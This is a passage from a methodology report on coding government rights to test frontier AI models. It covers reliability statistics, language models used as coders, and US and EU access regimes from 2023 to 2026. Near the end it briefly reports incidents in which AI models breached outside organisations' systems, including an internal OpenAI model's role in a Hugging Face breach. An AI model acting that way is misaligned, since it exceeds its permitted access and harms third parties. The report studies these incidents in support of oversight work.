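| Geometric mean | 0 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

A leads on the arithmetic mean whatever the missing code is, but it leads on the geometric mean only if its authority score is above about 0.16, so a coder would only need to check whether it passes that threshold. Partial knowledge narrows the range of possible scores. For example, if a search of the statutes has ruled out any legal power, authority can be at most 2, which rescales to 0.5, and A's upper limit on the arithmetic mean falls from 0.80 to 0.675.

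Cukierman and colleagues instead spread a missing component's weight over the others, as long as at least 70 percent of the total weight remained. This produces a single score, but it assumes that the missing component would score about as well as the others. A would get 0.73 under this method, but its true score, with 0.1 for authority, is 0.575.

Gaps in the data are rarely random. *Revisiting Central Bank Independence in the World* (Garriga, 2025) extended the same index to 192 countries and found that the countries missing from earlier datasets tended to have less independent central banks. Earlier work may therefore have overestimated independence worldwide. Missing data on AI access could bias scores in either direction, because a secret programme may be strong or weak.

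Entering 0 for everything the coder couldn't find is worse. Wang and colleagues deliberately did this, so their 0 covers both companies that do nothing and companies that publish nothing. Eleven of the 16 companies scored 0 percent on protecting model weights, though the researchers acknowledge that a company may have good security reasons not to disclose its protections. The rule is defensible in a study meant to press companies to disclose more, but in an access index it would record secret programmes as nonexistent.

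Questions that don't apply need a separate entry. Fourteen of the companies got full marks for labelling AI-made audio and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. If an agreement covers a model that has no classifiers, the coder should exclude the row on switching off classifiers from the sum and lower the maximum by 2.

### Counting provisions or fitting a model

Trade researchers have compared simple sums with something more sophisticated. Dür, Baccini and Elsig (2014), in *The design of international trade agreements*, coded 587 agreements on more than 100 items and measured their depth in two main ways. One was a count from 0 to 7. An agreement got a point for aiming to remove nearly all tariffs, and a point for any substantive provision in each of six areas, such as services, investment or public procurement. A clause giving foreign service firms equal treatment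 counted, but a statement that the parties wished to open their markets did not. (The access codes should follow this rule. A developer that "hopes to explore" sharing its weights has promised nothing.)

The other measure came from a Rasch model, a statistical method first used for exams. It assumes that one hidden quantity, here depth, lies behind all the items, and that some items are harder to achieve than others. In its textbook form, the probability that an agreement with depth *θ* contains a provision of difficulty *b* is

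P = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*))

An agreement whose depth equals a provision's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of containing that provision. If the depth is two units higher than the difficulty, the chance is 88 percent. The computer estimates all the depths and difficulties together, based on which agreements contain which provisions. Dür and colleagues used 48 provisions.

The two measures had a correlation of 0.90, which supports using a simple count. A high correlation is partly to be expected, because the textbook model gives the same depth to any two agreements with the same number of provisions, whichever provisions they contain. It therefore ranks agreements in the same order as a count of the same items and changes only the distances between them. Dür and colleagues describe their items as differing in "discriminatory power", which suggests they used a looser version that can also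 change the order. A third measure, from factor analysis, had a correlation of only about 0.64 with the other two, although all three led to the same conclusions about trade.

An access index has too few cases for such a model, with perhaps a few dozen regimes and many unknown codes. A bigger problem is that the model uses a single hidden quantity, which implies that an office with a rare, deep kind of access is likely to have most of the common, shallow kinds as well. The Q-4 agreement is a counterexample. The scheme therefore uses a plain sum of the nine model access codes, with a maximum of 18, and reports the nine codes beside it.

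### When to publish a profile

A profile lists the score on each dimension and doesn't combine them. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates six AI governance arrangements this way. They range from software that American courts use in sentencing to the EU AI Act and the voluntary commitments of AI companies. Rost asks the same six questions about each and answers "strong", "adequate", "strained" or "failing". These are the ratings for the UK AI Security Institute:

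| Dimension | What Rost asks | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can the people bound by decisions accept the reasons for them? | strained |
| Accountability | Must anyone explain their conduct to a body that can impose consequences? | adequate |
| Corrigibility | Can outsiders correct or halt the AI system? | failing |
| Non-domination | Can affected people contest decisions? | strained |
| Subsidiarity | Are decisions made at the lowest level that works? | adequate |
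| Institutional resilience | Would the arrangement survive a shock? | strained |

The "failing" comes from the institute's lack of legal powers. In an average, the two "adequate" ratings would partly cover it up.

At one point Rost counts how many of each arrangement's ratings are "strained" or "failing", and gets four for the institute and six for the voluntary commitments. This count treats the two ratings as equally bad, so it doesn't show that four of the commitments' six are "failing" but only one of the institute's four. Profiles lose information too. The EU AI Act and the American sentencing tools get identical ratings on all six dimensions for quite different reasons, so readers also need the evidence behind each rating. Rost acknowledges that one person made all 36 judgements, marks the borderline ones, and calls testing by independent raters the most important next step.

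The access scheme always requires a published profile. It adds a single number only if all three aggregation rules rank the regimes in the same order, and that order stays the same across the ranges for unknown codes and under reasonable changes in the weights. This test is a new proposal, and regimes A and B fail it. If one regime is at least as good as another on every dimension, readers can see that from the profile and hardly need the number.

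A change in a profile can be newsworthy and give officials something to act on, as in "the government's right to see models before release has gone from 20 days to five". If a single score fell from 0.61 to 0.57, an official would have to go back to the profile to find out what had changed. A profile may attract fewer readers than a single score, however, and journalists may average it themselves if no overall score is published. Wang and colleagues cite research on an index of technology companies' respect for users' rights, which found that its scores gave campaigners clear and newsworthy material.

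### Agreement beyond chance

Intercoder reliability is easy to overstate, because two coders who guess will often agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the share of records on which two coders agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each code, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

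Suppose two coders separately decide whether each of 40 records contains a binding right. In both cases below, they agree on 32 records, or 80 percent.

| | Both yes | Both no | Only first coder yes | Only second coder yes | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right is common | 16 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 50% | 0.6 |
| Right is rare | 0 | 32 | 4 | 4 | 82% | −0.11 |

In the first case each coder says yes to half the records. By chance they would both say yes to a quarter of them and both say no to another quarter, so *p*ₑ is 0.5 and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6. In the second case each coder says yes to only 10 percent, finding four binding rights, none of which the other coder found. By chance they would both say yes to 1 percent and both say no to 81 percent, so *p*ₑ is 0.82 and kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about −0.11.

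Binding rights over AI models made up only six of the 136 evaluation provisions that Schwab and colleagues coded. A coder who never recorded a binding provision would agree with a perfect coder on 130 of the 136, or 96 percent, but the kappa would be 0.

*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how people interrupt AI agents, reports kappas of 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 for three coding decisions. It argues that kappa understates agreement when most cases fall into one category, and should be read together with the raw agreement rate. This is partly right. If the coders in the second case had agreed on two binding rights, disagreed on four records and agreed on the other 34, their raw agreement would be 90 percent but their kappa only 0.44. But people will use an access index to look up the few "yes" records, so the low kappa is mostly deserved. Publishing the four counts lets readers judge for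 themselves.

Raw agreement is not enough on its own because coders sometimes agree by chance. Wang and colleagues report that their two scorers agreed on 363 of 480 scores (75.6 percent) and call this substantial. They don't report kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, but about 53 percent of the final scores were "yes". If each scorer said yes at that rate, they would agree by chance about 50 percent of the time and kappa would be about 0.51, which most researchers would call moderate.

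Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if all the entries were shuffled at random. For the two cases above, alpha is 0.605 and −0.10, close to kappa. Alpha works with more than two coders and with missing data, and its version for ranks treats 0 versus 4 as a larger disagreement than 3 versus 4. That makes it the better choice for most of the access codes. U has no place in the ranking, so coders need to check separately how often they agree that something is unknown.

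Krippendorff's convention is that an alpha of at least 0.80 is reliable, one between 0.667 and 0.80 supports only tentative conclusions, and anything lower is inadequate. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) uses these cutoffs to sort 46 language models. The cutoffs are hard to apply to small samples. With 40 records, a kappa of 0.6 has a margin of error of about 0.25 either way, so the true value could be poor or excellent. Halving that margin would take 160 records.

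### Language models as coders

A model can code hundreds of records in an afternoon, and in recent studies good models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), two people and a model sorted software engineering papers into 22 kinds of problem. The two people had a kappa of 0.62 with each other, and the model had a kappa between 0.64 and 0.80 with them. On a simpler three-way question, the people agreed slightly better with each other (0.68) than the model did with them (0.59 to 0.68). *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found the same general pattern for the more capable models, even with long codebooks that experts had written for human coders.

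Matching human coders can be a low standard, because human coders sometimes agree poorly with each other. In one of the replications in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, the human coders had an alpha of only 0.51, and those in the original study had 0.45. Both are well below Krippendorff's minimum for drawing any conclusions.

The codebook's wording seems to affect agreement a great deal. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), six models labelled 198 conversations and matched the author's own labels with kappas of 0.84 to 0.91. With an earlier and rougher set of rules, the same models had kappas of 0.68 to 0.81. On another set of 50 conversations, three people using the codebook had an alpha of 0.46. It rose to 0.79 after discussion, but according to the paper this mostly reflects one person's rulings. Agreement measured after discussion shows that the coders settled their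 differences, but it doesn't show whether the codebook is clear.

Results on law and policy documents are encouraging but not decisive. In *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Deductive Qualitative Coding*, Hila and Hauser (2025) had ChatGPT sort summaries of US Supreme Court cases into 21 policy areas, using four prompting methods. The best method had ChatGPT link the evidence to the definitions before answering. Its alpha against the existing human labels was 0.746, which is in the tentative range, though newer models would probably do better.

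The closest match to the access scheme is *Silent on Code?* (Ho, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study of university rules. It used Claude Opus 5.5 to find and code the AI guidance of 27 Canadian institutions, mostly as 0 for absent, 1 for mentioned or 2 for substantive. The model then recoded eight of the institutions, reading the main documents in full. It matched its first answer on 191 of 216 codes, with a weighted kappa of 0.86. The paper notes that this "shows consistency, not validity", because the same model did both rounds and could repeat its own mistakes.

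Their second round also found a systematic error. Of the 22 ranked codes that changed, 21 went up, because the model had first worked partly from search extracts and missed relevant text. An access index would be very prone to this error because access clauses can be so short. A model that codes from extracts will enter too many zeros, and a second model working from the same extracts will agree with it.

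Disagreement between models is a useful warning. In *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, Kim and Mitchell (2026) had pairs of AI coders label material separately and then argue about their differences. Accuracy was higher with shorter codebooks. It was also higher where the coders argued hard and didn't settle, so an easy consensus between two models doesn't guarantee that they are right. People can also agree on a wrong answer, which is why *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) does not treat human consensus as the truth.

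For the access scheme, a model is most useful as an extra coder that reads every document in full and has to quote the passage that supports each code. People should still make the final decision on any code that would surprise a reader, such as a binding right or a confirmed absence.

### From pilot to published version

Several of these studies offer parts of a working procedure. In *AI Watermarking*, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) built a codebook for laws and policy papers by coding 31 documents over six rounds, with a discussion after each. They reached a kappa of 0.86, then coded the remaining 18 documents separately. That kappa seems to come from the documents that shaped the codebook, so agreement on new documents may be lower. Dür and colleagues had two people code every trade agreement and a referee settle the differences, and kappas were above 0.75 for nearly all variables.

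The procedure below is a new proposal that borrows from both.

1. **Pilot.** Two people code about 30 records separately, compare them, and write down a rule for each disagreement. The sample should include more binding rights than chance would supply, or the coders will get no practice with them. Three rounds are probably enough.
2. **Freeze.** The codebook becomes version 1.0, and nobody changes it during the next step.
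3. **Test.** The same two people code at least 150 new records, drawn at random, without talking to each other. They publish raw agreement, alpha and the full table of answers for every field, all from before any discussion.
4. **Repair.** A field with an alpha below 0.667 stays out of every total until a clearer rule passes a new test. A field between 0.667 and 0.80 carries a flag.
5. **Code everything twice.** A language model adds a third set of codes without seeing the other two. A referee settles the differences, and the dataset keeps the original codes next to the final one.

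Coding everything twice is expensive, but an index of government access will have only hundreds of records. If money is short, coders can double-code every authority field and a random sample of the rest. A low alpha doesn't always mean the coders were careless. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.222 in a worked example and treats it as a reason to check the experts' labels as well as the instructions to the model.

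Codebooks change after publication because regimes do things nobody planned for. Ho and colleagues added an item after coding six institutions, then recoded those six. Coders using the access scheme should do the same. A change that could alter any existing code produces a new main version, such as 2.0, and coders review every old record. A clarification that alters no codes produces a minor version, such as 1.1.

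The data need their own version numbers because a new document can show that an old code was wrong even if the coding rules haven't changed. Garriga found central bank statutes that earlier searches had missed, corrected the older figures, labeled the result version 3 and stated how much it adds (Garriga 2025). A related index, covered in Romelli's *Notes on the Central Bank Independence* (2024), adds questions on the banks' finances and disclosure. Its different name should keep readers from confusing its scores with the old ones. Even careful projects make mistakes with version numbers. For example, the website for the trade agreement data (DESTA 2025) offers version 2.3 of its depth index, but the suggested citation is to version 2.2.

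If scores are published without the codebook's version number, a change in the coding rules can look like a change in access. Suppose version 1 of the access codebook counted lead time back from public release, and version 2 counted it back from the first day any outsider could use the model. The Office's score for access to Q-6 would drop from 2 to 1, even though the date it received the model hadn't changed. If a chart took its 2026 figures from version 1 and its 2027 figures from version 2, Ruritania would seem to be losing early access to models.

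## The United States coded at five dates, 2023 to 2026

All five dates are scored with the same version of the codebook. In early 2024 the government could require developers to report on their models but had no right to test them. By the end of 2026 it held written agreements to test models from at least five developers, but it had dropped the reporting requirement.

The table covers rights and leaves out general powers, such as the FTC's power to demand documents. A range means the evidence rules out only the codes outside it. The six developers are the same at all five dates: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI and Meta.

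| Right | 31 Jan 2024 | 30 Sept 2024 | 28 Feb 2025 | 1 June 2026 | 5 Dec 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 0 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1–2 | first testing agreements date from August 2024 |
| Other eight kinds of model access | 0 | U | U | U | U | agreements unpublished |
| Timing, models | – | 1–3 | 1–3 | 1–3 | 1–3 | access before release, number of days unpublished |
| Authority, models | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | standing agreements |
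| Test results without safeguards | 1–3 | 1–3 | U | U | U | reporting duty, revoked January 2025 |
| Test results with safeguards | 1–3 | 1–3 | U | U | U | same |
| Safety mitigations | 1–3 | 1–3 | U | U | U | same |
| Training data | U | U | U | U | U | duty covered training, without naming data |
| Deployment settings | 0 | U | U | U | U | outside the duty; agreements may cover them |
| Internal deployment | 0–2 | U | U | U | U | duty covered development, without naming internal use |
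| Timing, information | 3 | 3 | U | U | U | duty began with planned training |
| Authority, information | 3 | 3 | 0–2 | 0–2 | 0–2 | legal duty, then agreements at most |
| Developers with testing agreements | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 | at least 5 | public announcements |
| Classified programme, all model access | – | – | – | – | U | created in June 2026, terms unpublished |
| Classified programme, authority | – | – | – | – | 0–2 | voluntary |

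### Reports without models

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2, printed in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or intended to. The term meant, roughly, a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security or public health. Companies had to report on:

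- current and planned training, and how they protected it from intruders
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and the safety measures that went with them

Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second had to report those too. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would reach 10²⁶ operations in less than twelve days. Officials would therefore learn who planned to train a covered model and where someone could train one.

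The 90 days ended on 28 January 2024, so a snapshot taken on 1 January would have missed the duty. The order instructed Commerce rather than the companies, so the codes for 31 January are flagged as depending on Commerce having acted on time.

The authority code is 3 because the order relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order specifies no penalty for a company that fails to report. A coder who could show that the Act's own penalties applied here would enter 4.

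Before NIST issued guidance on red-teaming, companies had to hand over the results of "any" red-teaming they had done on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. "Any" includes tests with and without safeguards, so both kinds of results are coded at least 1. A higher code would depend on how much detail Commerce asked for. Internal deployment could be coded 2 if the reports covered staff use, but no report can justify a 3, which requires officials to watch the model in use.

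None of this gave officials a model to test. The order required the Energy Department to build tools within 270 days to check whether models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats, but no company had to supply a model for testing. The zeros for model access are based on NIST's later description of its August 2024 agreements as the first of their kind. That description comes from a press release, but NIST would have known about any earlier agreement.

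### A high point of less than five months

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, as the testing centre was then called, announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda set up a framework for the institute "to receive access to major new models" before and after release. That supports a score of at least 1 for timing and at least 1 for queries, since testers can't do much without queries.

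*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding. They can still score 2 for authority, because a 2 requires only a written commitment made before anyone asks for a particular model. NIST's description suggests such a commitment, but it is one party's summary of an unpublished text, so the code is flagged. If the memoranda only describe what happens when a company offers a model, the correct code is 1.

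For the rest of 2024, developers were legally required to report to the government, which also had agreements to test models. No other date in the table has both.

The reporting duty ended on 20 January 2025, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. The revocation is one line in a list of 78 orders and memoranda in the Federal Register's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). A separate section directed White House officials to review what agencies had done under those orders and rescind or amend it as appropriate, so agency actions were not all cancelled automatically. Commerce's requests to companies could in theory have stayed in effect for a few more weeks. The coder ends the reporting duty on 20 January and flags the date.

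The memoranda remained in effect after the revocation. NIST updated its announcement of them two weeks later, on 4 February 2025, and in May 2026 it described the partnerships as renegotiated. The code for authority over information therefore fell from 3 to at most 2, while the codes for model access did not change. The codes for test results and mitigations became U, because the memoranda may entitle the institute to some of the same material.

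Including general powers would hide this drop. The FTC could demand documents on all five dates, so authority over information would score 3 throughout. But a general power to demand documents creates no duty to report until an agency uses it, whereas the 2023 order called for continuing reports from every company developing or intending to develop a covered model.

### NIST's announcement of May 2026

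The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI raised the number of participating developers from two to five. NIST's announcement on 5 May 2026 contains the best official evidence of government access in practice, though it is only a few paragraphs long.

| What NIST disclosed | What a coder can enter |
|---|---|
| testing before release, and assessment afterwards | timing at least 1; two of the four stages of a model's life |
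| developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards | in practice, at least 1 for either switched-off classifiers or a helpful-only model |
| evaluators from across government may take part | onward sharing within the government |
| the agreements support testing in classified environments | no change to any depth code |
| more than 40 completed evaluations | access happened; depth not established |

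NIST did not mention weights, fine-tuning, training data, training checkpoints, reasoning traces, output probabilities, activations or the number of days testers get, so each is coded U. A brief announcement could easily omit all of these even if the agreements provided them. For example, fine-tuning would be coded U whether testers had retrained every model they received or none of them.

The 40 evaluations are hard to interpret because NIST did not break them down by developer or by whether they took place before or after the model's release. Some may have been of models that anyone can download, which the centre can test without an agreement. If all 40 took place after the first agreements, the centre completed about two a month.

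It is also unclear what changed in the renegotiation. In 2024 NIST described joint research on capabilities, safety risks and ways to reduce them, and the institute planned to give the companies feedback in close collaboration with its British counterpart. In 2026 the stated subjects were national security and international competition in AI, with no mention of Britain. The agreements may have narrowed, or the new administration may have chosen to emphasise different parts of them. Neither announcement makes clear what the American testers may share with foreign partners, so that field is coded U on both dates.

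Six days after the announcement, the Commerce Department's link to it stopped working. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the link led to an error page and later to the centre's website. There is no evidence that the agreements changed, so the codes stay the same. But a coder who had saved only the link would have lost the source for half a dozen entries.

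### Section 3 of the June order

The snapshot for June 2026 is dated the 1st because Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the 2nd. Section 3 of the order gave officials 60 days to set up the classified hacking test and the voluntary framework. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building would qualify as a "covered frontier model", but the NSA's director can apply that label without the developer's consent. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute think tank: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." His fairness concern has merit because a company can't see or contest the test behind the label. But the label doesn't raise an access code, because it doesn't give anyone access to a model.

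The order provides for government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and leaves the requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure to the framework. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists other matters the law firm expected officials to work out later, including what materials developers would provide, how the government would handle weights, how long the window would last and who would receive access. The framework might settle these matters but is still unpublished, so all nine model access codes for the classified programme are U.

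The 30-day window was longer in an earlier draft, which Trump was due to sign on 21 May but rejected hours beforehand. According to the lobbying firm BGR, that draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. Little else changed, and Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the signed text nearly identical to the leaked draft.

| Longest window | Weekdays it contains | Timing code if a developer grants all of it |
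|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as some in the industry wanted | 10 | 1 |
| 30 days, as signed | 20 to 22 | 2, or 1 if public holidays leave fewer than 20 business days |
| 90 days, as drafted | 64 or 65 | 2 |

The cut from 90 days to 30 therefore hardly affects the timing code, although it removes two-thirds of the time testers might have had. Only the duration field would show the reduction. Nobody ever had a right to 90 days of access, and developers do not have to grant any of the 30.

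Subsection (c), the clause on mandatory licensing, provides that nothing in section 3 may be read as authorising a licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. This wording, from the Federal Register, is narrower than the explicit prohibition Defense One describes. The clause does not stop Congress from passing such a requirement or take away powers that agencies have under other laws. Ten days after signing the order, the government used export law to require a licence before foreigners could use two of Anthropic's models. A coder should use the clause to cap this programme's authority code at 2, not as evidence that no American licensing power exists.

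### From June to December

The order added a second recipient and a second route to the models, but no public evidence shows that the route is in use. An NSA official said in August that the agency wanted access to "all the models", but that statement did not establish that the programme was fully operating or that any company had supplied a model through it, so practice is coded U.

Officials did disclose one limit on breadth. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that the White House excluded open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from the voluntary testing. Officials can test such a model thoroughly after its release, but the developer can't recall it by then, so a warning would come too late. The 2023 order made no exception for open-weight models.

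The new programme also covers fewer risks than the 2023 order, which required companies to report on subjects including biological weapons, hacking and self-replication. The classified test covers only hacking. The testing centre's own agreements cover national security risks in general.

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework. Commenting may make the companies more willing to take part and the terms easier for them to accept, but it doesn't change how the United States is coded.

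In September Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. According to the Associated Press story carried by ABC News on 8 November, the administration had not disclosed how it would monitor the companies. A company's promise to police itself gives officials no access, so the pact doesn't raise any of the codes in the table.

The same story is the newest evidence for the December column. In April, two White House officials were invited to help manage the centre, according to a report that Reuters relayed in October. That invitation, the centre's halted reports and its informal reporting line to the White House affect only the secrecy and independence fields. The centre's rights to test models appear to be the same on 5 December as on 1 June, and the last-checked field shows how recent the evidence is. Meta, which the government asked for access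 in June, may have signed an agreement since.

### Low and high readings of the unknowns

The nine codes for model access add up to a maximum of 18, as do the six codes for information. The next table shows the totals with every unknown set first to its lowest possible value and then to its highest.

| | Jan 2024 | Sept 2024 | Feb 2025 | June 2026 | Dec 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | 0 | 1–18 | 1–18 | 1–18 | 1–18 |
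| Information | 3–14 | 3–18 | 0–18 | 0–18 | 0–18 |
| **Sum, unknowns lowest** | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Sum, unknowns highest** | 14 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 |

(These are the codes for the testing agreements and the reporting duty. Adding the classified programme would not change the ranges.)

If the unknowns are coded at their lowest values, the government's rights peak in September 2024, fall by three-quarters and never recover, ending 2026 below their January 2024 level. If they are coded at their highest values, its rights more than double in 2024 and never fall. Both series follow the codebook, so a critic of the administration could publish the first and a supporter the second. The scheme's rules therefore forbid publishing a single number here, because the order of the dates depends on how the unknowns are coded.

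Neither series changes after February 2025, although the number of developers rose from two to five and a new programme began. The totals measure depth and kinds of information, so they do not reflect increases in breadth.

A score for authority would mislead in a different way, by hiding two opposite changes. Between January 2024 and December 2026, authority over models rose from 0 to 2, while authority over information fell from 3 to at most 2. The average of the two codes changes little, from 1.5 to between 1 and 2.

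Whether the government gained from the change depends on what it wants to know. Officials can probably learn more about how much a model could help a hacker by testing a version with its safeguards removed than by reading the developer's account of its own tests. The 2023 reporting duty was better for finding out which models exist, including those a company never plans to sell, because it began before training and did not depend on anyone's consent. That duty lasted just under a year, though, and the right to receive reports doesn't establish how useful they were.

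Some of the uncertainty would be easy to remove. If NIST published a clause promising it test results, with and without safeguards, and a list of mitigations, the lowest possible sum for December 2026 would rise from 1 to 4, matching September 2024. The authority code for that information would be 2 instead of 3, because a developer could still end the agreement.

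## The European Union, United Kingdom, California and China compared

The American government gets access to models mainly through agreements that developers can leave. The European Union can fine a developer for refusing access, the United Kingdom relies on consent, California receives reports but no models, and China requires companies to file many AI services with the state. The EU has by far the strongest rights of these four, but the UK has the best-documented record of examining models.

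The table codes the four regimes on the rights in force on 5 December 2026 and on practice over the two years before, because few tests are under way on any given date. Model access and information are again totals, each with a maximum of 18. The table leaves out general legal powers and anything developers publish for everyone, because these would raise all four regimes' scores alike.

| Recipient | Measure | Right | Practice | Reason for a contested or unknown code |
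|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Model access | 13–18 | U | rules may not cover helpful-only versions or checkpoints; no evaluation made public |
| EU AI Office | Information | 15–18 | 1–18 | reach over internal models disputed; companies' answers not public |
| EU AI Office | Timing, models | 0–3 | U | no notice period in the rules |
| EU AI Office | Authority, models | 4 | – | – |
| EU AI Office | Authority, information | 4 | – | – |
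| UK AI Security Institute | Model access | U | 3–18 | no statute, but agreements may promise something |
| UK AI Security Institute | Information | U | 1–18 | same |
| UK AI Security Institute | Timing, models | U | 0 for some models, at least 1 for others | developers decide each time |
| UK AI Security Institute | Authority, models and information | 1–2 | – | 2 only if an agreement covers future models |
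| California | Model access | 0 | U | no right, but officials may have had informal access |
| California | Information | 1–8 | U | contents of the summaries not fixed; reports confidential |
| California | Authority, models | 0 | – | – |
| California | Authority, information | 4 | – | a court imposes the penalty |
| China | Model access | U | U | duty to give "technical support" undefined |
| China | Information | 3–15 | U | level of detail unclear |
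| China | Timing, models | U | U | assessment and filing have different deadlines |
| China | Authority, models | U | – | same undefined duty |
| China | Authority, information | 4 | – | – |

### Three European powers and a fine

Articles 91 to 93 of the EU AI Act let officials ask for information, then examine a model, then require changes. Under Article 91, the European Commission may ask a provider for the documentation the Act requires the provider to keep, or for any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the possible fines. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first, but does not have to.

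The next power, in the European Commission's *Article 92*, is to evaluate the model itself. After consulting a board of member states' representatives, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check that its provider is complying, but only if the information it got under Article 91 was insufficient. It may also evaluate the most capable models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", to investigate systemic risks. In that case it doesn't have to ask for documents first, so an official could start by testing whether a model can hack into a power station.

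Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This is a power to act, so it doesn't raise any access code. The coder enters "own" in the AI Office's field for power to act on findings.

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3 percent cap applies above a turnover of €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion can be fined up to €600 million. Companies can be fined for withholding information or for refusing access to a model, so the authority code is 4 for both.

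A fine would take some time because the Commission first has to send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### What the Commission may ask to see

The Act mentions only interfaces, source code and "further appropriate technical means". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is far more specific. It lists these kinds of access:

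- programming interfaces
- internal access
- source code
- model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while using the model

Access may also include every level that the provider gives its own employees. The provider must remove technical constraints that would seriously impede the evaluation. The Commission can set minimum speeds, which should prevent the very low rate limits that some private evaluators have faced. It can also make the provider turn off logging of the Commission's tests, which settles the conflict over logs in the examiner's favour, at least on paper.

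Most of the codes follow from the clause on employees. Developers' staff can switch off classifiers, read raw reasoning traces, fine-tune a model and study its activations, so the AI Office's right scores 2 for each of these, and for queries and output probabilities. Weights score 1 or 2, because "access" to weights might mean running programs on the developer's servers rather than holding a copy. Helpful-only versions and training checkpoints could each score from 0 to 2, because Article 92 gives access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and a developer could argue that a version without refusals, or one saved halfway through training, is a different model. The total is between 13 and 18.

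The codes for the EU describe the most the Commission can demand. Access has to be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, so a check on a provider's copyright policy would hardly justify a copy of the weights. The 30 days in the American executive order are also a maximum, but the developer decides how much of that time to grant, whereas in the EU the Commission decides and the developer has to comply or go to court. In court, a developer might argue that the implementing rules go further than the Act, which never mentions weights. The Act's wording is broad enough that this argument could well fail, but it is a reason to flag the code.

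Timing is harder to code because neither text requires access a set number of days before release. The implementing rules do let the Commission stop a model from reaching the market as an interim measure, if the case is urgent and there is already some evidence of an infringement. Providers also have to tell the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. An evaluation before release therefore looks possible, but no provision guarantees one.

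### How much of this the AI Office has used

The powers have applied since 2 August 2026, and the implementing rules came into force eight days later. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first choice, with formal powers to be used if those are not enough. The AI Office had already been receiving information through such dialogues since 2025, including on how developers assess and reduce systemic risks. This supports a practice code of at least 1 for safety mitigations.

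The first known formal step came in October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report of 14 October that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests and said they covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. According to Euronews, the requests concerned OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and an Anthropic model that got into three outside organisations' systems. The AI Office had already reviewed documents the companies supplied voluntarily and found them insufficient.

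Articles 91 and 92 foresee this sequence, and if the answers are also insufficient, the AI Office could request access to the models. But legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act's rules apply to providers that place models on the EU market, and an internal-only research model had the largest role in the Hugging Face breach. The scheme therefore codes the right to information about internal deployment as 0 to 3. OpenAI's and Anthropic's responses are not public, so most of the practice codes are U.

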